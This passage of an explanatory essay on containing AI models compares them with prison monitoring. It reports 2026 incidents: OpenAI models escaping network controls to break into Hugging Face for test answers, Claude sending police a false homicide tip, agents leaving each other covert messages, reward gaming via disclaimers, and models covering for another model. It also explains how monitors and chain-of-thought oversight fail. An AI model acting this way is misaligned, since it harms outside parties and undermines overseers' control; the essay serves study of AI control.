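Strict containment therefore applies mainly to the first stage, when OpenAI knows least about how a model behaves. The company describes moving to the second stage as a large change in risk, because a mistake can then directly affect the systems it uses to build its models.

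### Two and a half hours in September

On 20 September 2026, during a training exercise, an OpenAI research model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for answers. A gap in the network restrictions let it reach the real internet, where it sent a question to another company's chatbot.

Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection worked, but the access control and the response both failed without the model having persuaded anyone of anything.

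OpenAI had prepared a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe) for such training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that this argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks at two independent layers of the network. It also abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, describes safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation as an aspiration.

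In August, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff were expected to pause a run if they could not dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. The September run continued for five times that long.

OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central switch that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the switch itself breaks down. Stopping on failure is a safer default than that of the federal prisons' email system, which delivered messages when nobody had time to read them. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to stop the run. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding, a faster switch would have saved little time. Unannounced drills, timed from the first alert, would show whether the whole response has become faster.

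An earlier failure was more serious. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got past the controls that kept them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's hidden answers. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service the models had misused became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and that OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The timing suggests that OpenAI discovered the problem through the breakdown rather than through monitoring, which did not yet cover every run that used tools.

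The total number of escapes is uncertain. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 alleged escapes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and its related coverage. The state still has to prove that figure, and it could count only escapes that somebody had found.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found some of its own failures much later. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form, and bypassing limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

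On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip through a web form. Its instructions were to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page invited tips about an unsolved homicide. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

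Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out forms. A list of forbidden actions permits anything its author forgot to include. Federal prisons avoid this problem with telephone calls by letting inmates call only approved numbers. The tip was harmful because it was false and because of where it went, but it would have been hard to catch from the text alone, since honest witnesses write much the same thing.

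The delay probably occurred because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. It had acknowledged this practice in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After finding the tip and similar cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

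The same August post described three more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The outside partner that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away the evidence that the systems were real. The company began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

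The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives an idea of how often models reach the internet. Even if each of the four had done so in several runs, that would be about one transcript in tens of millions. Suffolk County's telephone software, by comparison, led to 38 reports per million calls. But in many of Anthropic's transcripts the model may have had no chance to reach the internet, and the scan could count only the cases it detected.

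| Incident in 2026 | What failed | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Access control, and probably detection | Apparently from a service breaking down |
| Claude models enter real systems during tests | Access control | By searching old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Instructions and detection | About two months later |
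| An OpenAI model contacts a chatbot | Access control and automatic shutdown | From a monitoring alert within 15 minutes |

Persuasion played no known part in any of these incidents, which is some evidence that companies should fix their networks before worrying about a model making an irresistible argument. But persuasion may be harder to detect than a forbidden connection, which leaves a record. An employee whom a model has talked into widening its access may appear to be making an ordinary decision.

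### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives monitors a kind of evidence that prison officers rarely get. But research by Anthropic and others has found that this written reasoning can misrepresent a model's motives or goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Training can make the problem worse. If a company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The number of mentions falls in both cases.

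A model can learn to hide things without deciding to, because training strengthens whatever avoids a penalty. OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce this risk, according to Fortune. Anthropic tries not to train on written reasoning at all, but it found that software errors had caused a fraction of its runs to do so.

OpenAI's newer monitors therefore start with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). The detectors pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, the tools it used and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose what share of its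 total computing it monitors. Even so, no prison could pay human listeners to cover all its inmates' communication for a fifth of its running costs.

A monitor with complete coverage can flag a forbidden connection but still miss a task that a model does badly on purpose, because the result may look just like an honest failure at something difficult. An operator could look for deliberate failures by giving the model pairs of equally hard tasks, one of which it might have a reason to do badly, and comparing the results. Prisons rarely face this problem because they don't rely on the quality of an inmate's letters.

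Correct alerts can also fail because people don't act on them. Software at Anthropic correctly flagged flawed training exercises, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Similarly, Rayful Edmond's drug calls continued because almost nobody acted when a monitor reported them.

### What an operator can do that a warden can't

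An operator can pause a model or return it to an earlier state. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. The company changed the exercises that had taught the model to do this and resumed training from a copy saved before the habit appeared. A warden has no similar way to make an inmate forget a code. But resetting a model does not undo its past actions, so the Philadelphia police would still have had the tip.

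An operator can also replay an incident with one detail changed, whereas a prison can only guess what an inmate might have done under different circumstances. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. That result weakens the excuse that the models were simply confused. The method works less well if a model can tell it is in a replay.

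The motives differ as well. An inmate who orders a murder usually wants the victim dead, whereas the models in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do well on a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means that the models strayed a long way from their developer's intentions, but not if it means that they had come to want to cause harm.

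The operator can therefore respond by setting better tasks, which would do little against a gang leader. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that an exercise is solvable, because a model facing an impossible one is more likely to look for a way round it. It also wants them to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of assuring it that there is none. These measures are not fully reliable, since Mythos 5 continued in the replay even when the risk was clearer.

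Unlike an inmate, a model has no lawyer whose letters the operator must leave unread, and by default it has no gang. Anthropic found that each of its security incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with others or conceal what it had done. At OpenAI, however, agents that were supposed to be isolated left one another messages during the July attack, and in another incident they used a public wiki, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Companies also create groups deliberately. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem.

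### Where an inmate is easier to guard

If each of those 10,000 agents wrote one page a minute, together they would produce 14.4 million pages a day. People could read only a tiny fraction and would depend on software to choose which pages. Long tasks add another difficulty because a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused employees' access to one long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, then added monitoring of whole sessions. Monitoring Edmond required the same approach, because he habitually spread the arrangements for a drug delivery over a dozen calls.

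An inmate is also about as clever as his guards, who can learn his slang. A model may already be better than its reviewers at the work they are checking, particularly in mathematics or computer security. OpenAI uses its strongest models to test its own barriers and expects models to do most security work soon. This is sensible, since few people could do the job as well or as quickly, but it means models will increasingly guard other models.

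A model that monitors another model may share its flaws. As with software that screens inmates' calls, a second monitor adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes, and two models that learned from similar data may well do that. A monitor could also favour another model. Anthropic has published case studies of models protecting another model and mislabelling a transcript. These show what can happen, but not how often it would happen in normal use.

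The people who act on a model's text also differ from a gang's associates. Slocum knew what he was delivering for the Aryan Brotherhood, and people like him can later become informants. An engineer who accepts flawed code from a model doesn't know anything is wrong, so he can't warn anyone, and questioning him would reveal little.

An AI operator has more to lose by intervening than a prison does, because it sells the model's output. Delaying a letter hurts the inmate and his family but doesn't change the prison's budget. Still, AI companies sometimes accept the loss. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models until it could satisfy its own safety standards.

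Finally, police can recapture an escaped inmate. If a model's files left the company, nobody could be sure of finding every copy.

### Answers from a short list

Some researchers would rather give up most of a model's usefulness than rely on monitors. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two versions of a system that only answers questions.

In a low-bandwidth oracle, people write a limited list of possible answers and the system picks one. A chemist might list 1,000 compounds and ask which is most likely to block a particular protein. The choice carries about ten bits of information, which leaves almost no room for persuasion, and she can test the compound herself. The design is safe only if she would be willing to test any of the thousand, because the system might choose the worst one on purpose.

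Small answers also add up. A system that answers fifty four-option questions a day can send 36,500 bits a year, enough for about 4,500 characters of text. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore propose rewarding the system only for its current answer, so that it gains nothing from a plan that spans many answers.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can write longer answers. Software hides randomly chosen answers from everyone and later scores them, for example by comparing a predicted price with the real one. The system earns a reward only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader, and its best policy is to answer every question as if nobody will read the reply. This works only for questions that software can eventually score. It also assumes that the system ends up pursuing the reward its designers intended. That assumption can fail. When Anthropic tried to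 reward a model for honesty, the model kept collecting the reward by adding more and more disclaimers.

Neither design could replace a coding agent. But companies already use something close to a low-bandwidth oracle when a monitor answers only "allow" or "stop". Those answers are too short to contain an argument or hide a long message. The restriction doesn't help if the monitor wrongly answers "allow", whether by mistake or on purpose, because a single "allow" may be enough to let the other model take a harmful action.

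### Can anyone prove that a box will hold?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no general method can do so. Their proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. The argument has four steps:

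1. Suppose a perfect checker exists. Given any program and input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program P that is harmless to run. Write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if P finishes, and causes none if P runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

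Containment is undecidable, meaning that no checker can give the right answer for every possible program. But an operator has only one particular system to contain, and may be able to prove useful things about the software that confines it. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. A later proof showed that seL4 can stop programs from passing information to one another, except through the timing of their actions, which is the kind of channel Lampson worried about.

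An operator can also accept an imperfect checker and refuse to run any program it can't clear, though this will block some harmless programs. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every computer virus without error, but antivirus software has still been useful.

If the operator cuts a model off after a fixed number of words, the model always finishes, so the halting problem disappears. The operator still has to predict how people will act on the words, which depends on facts outside the program. Even with unlimited computing power, a warden could not have worked out from Mills's letter about a baby that "a boy" meant war.
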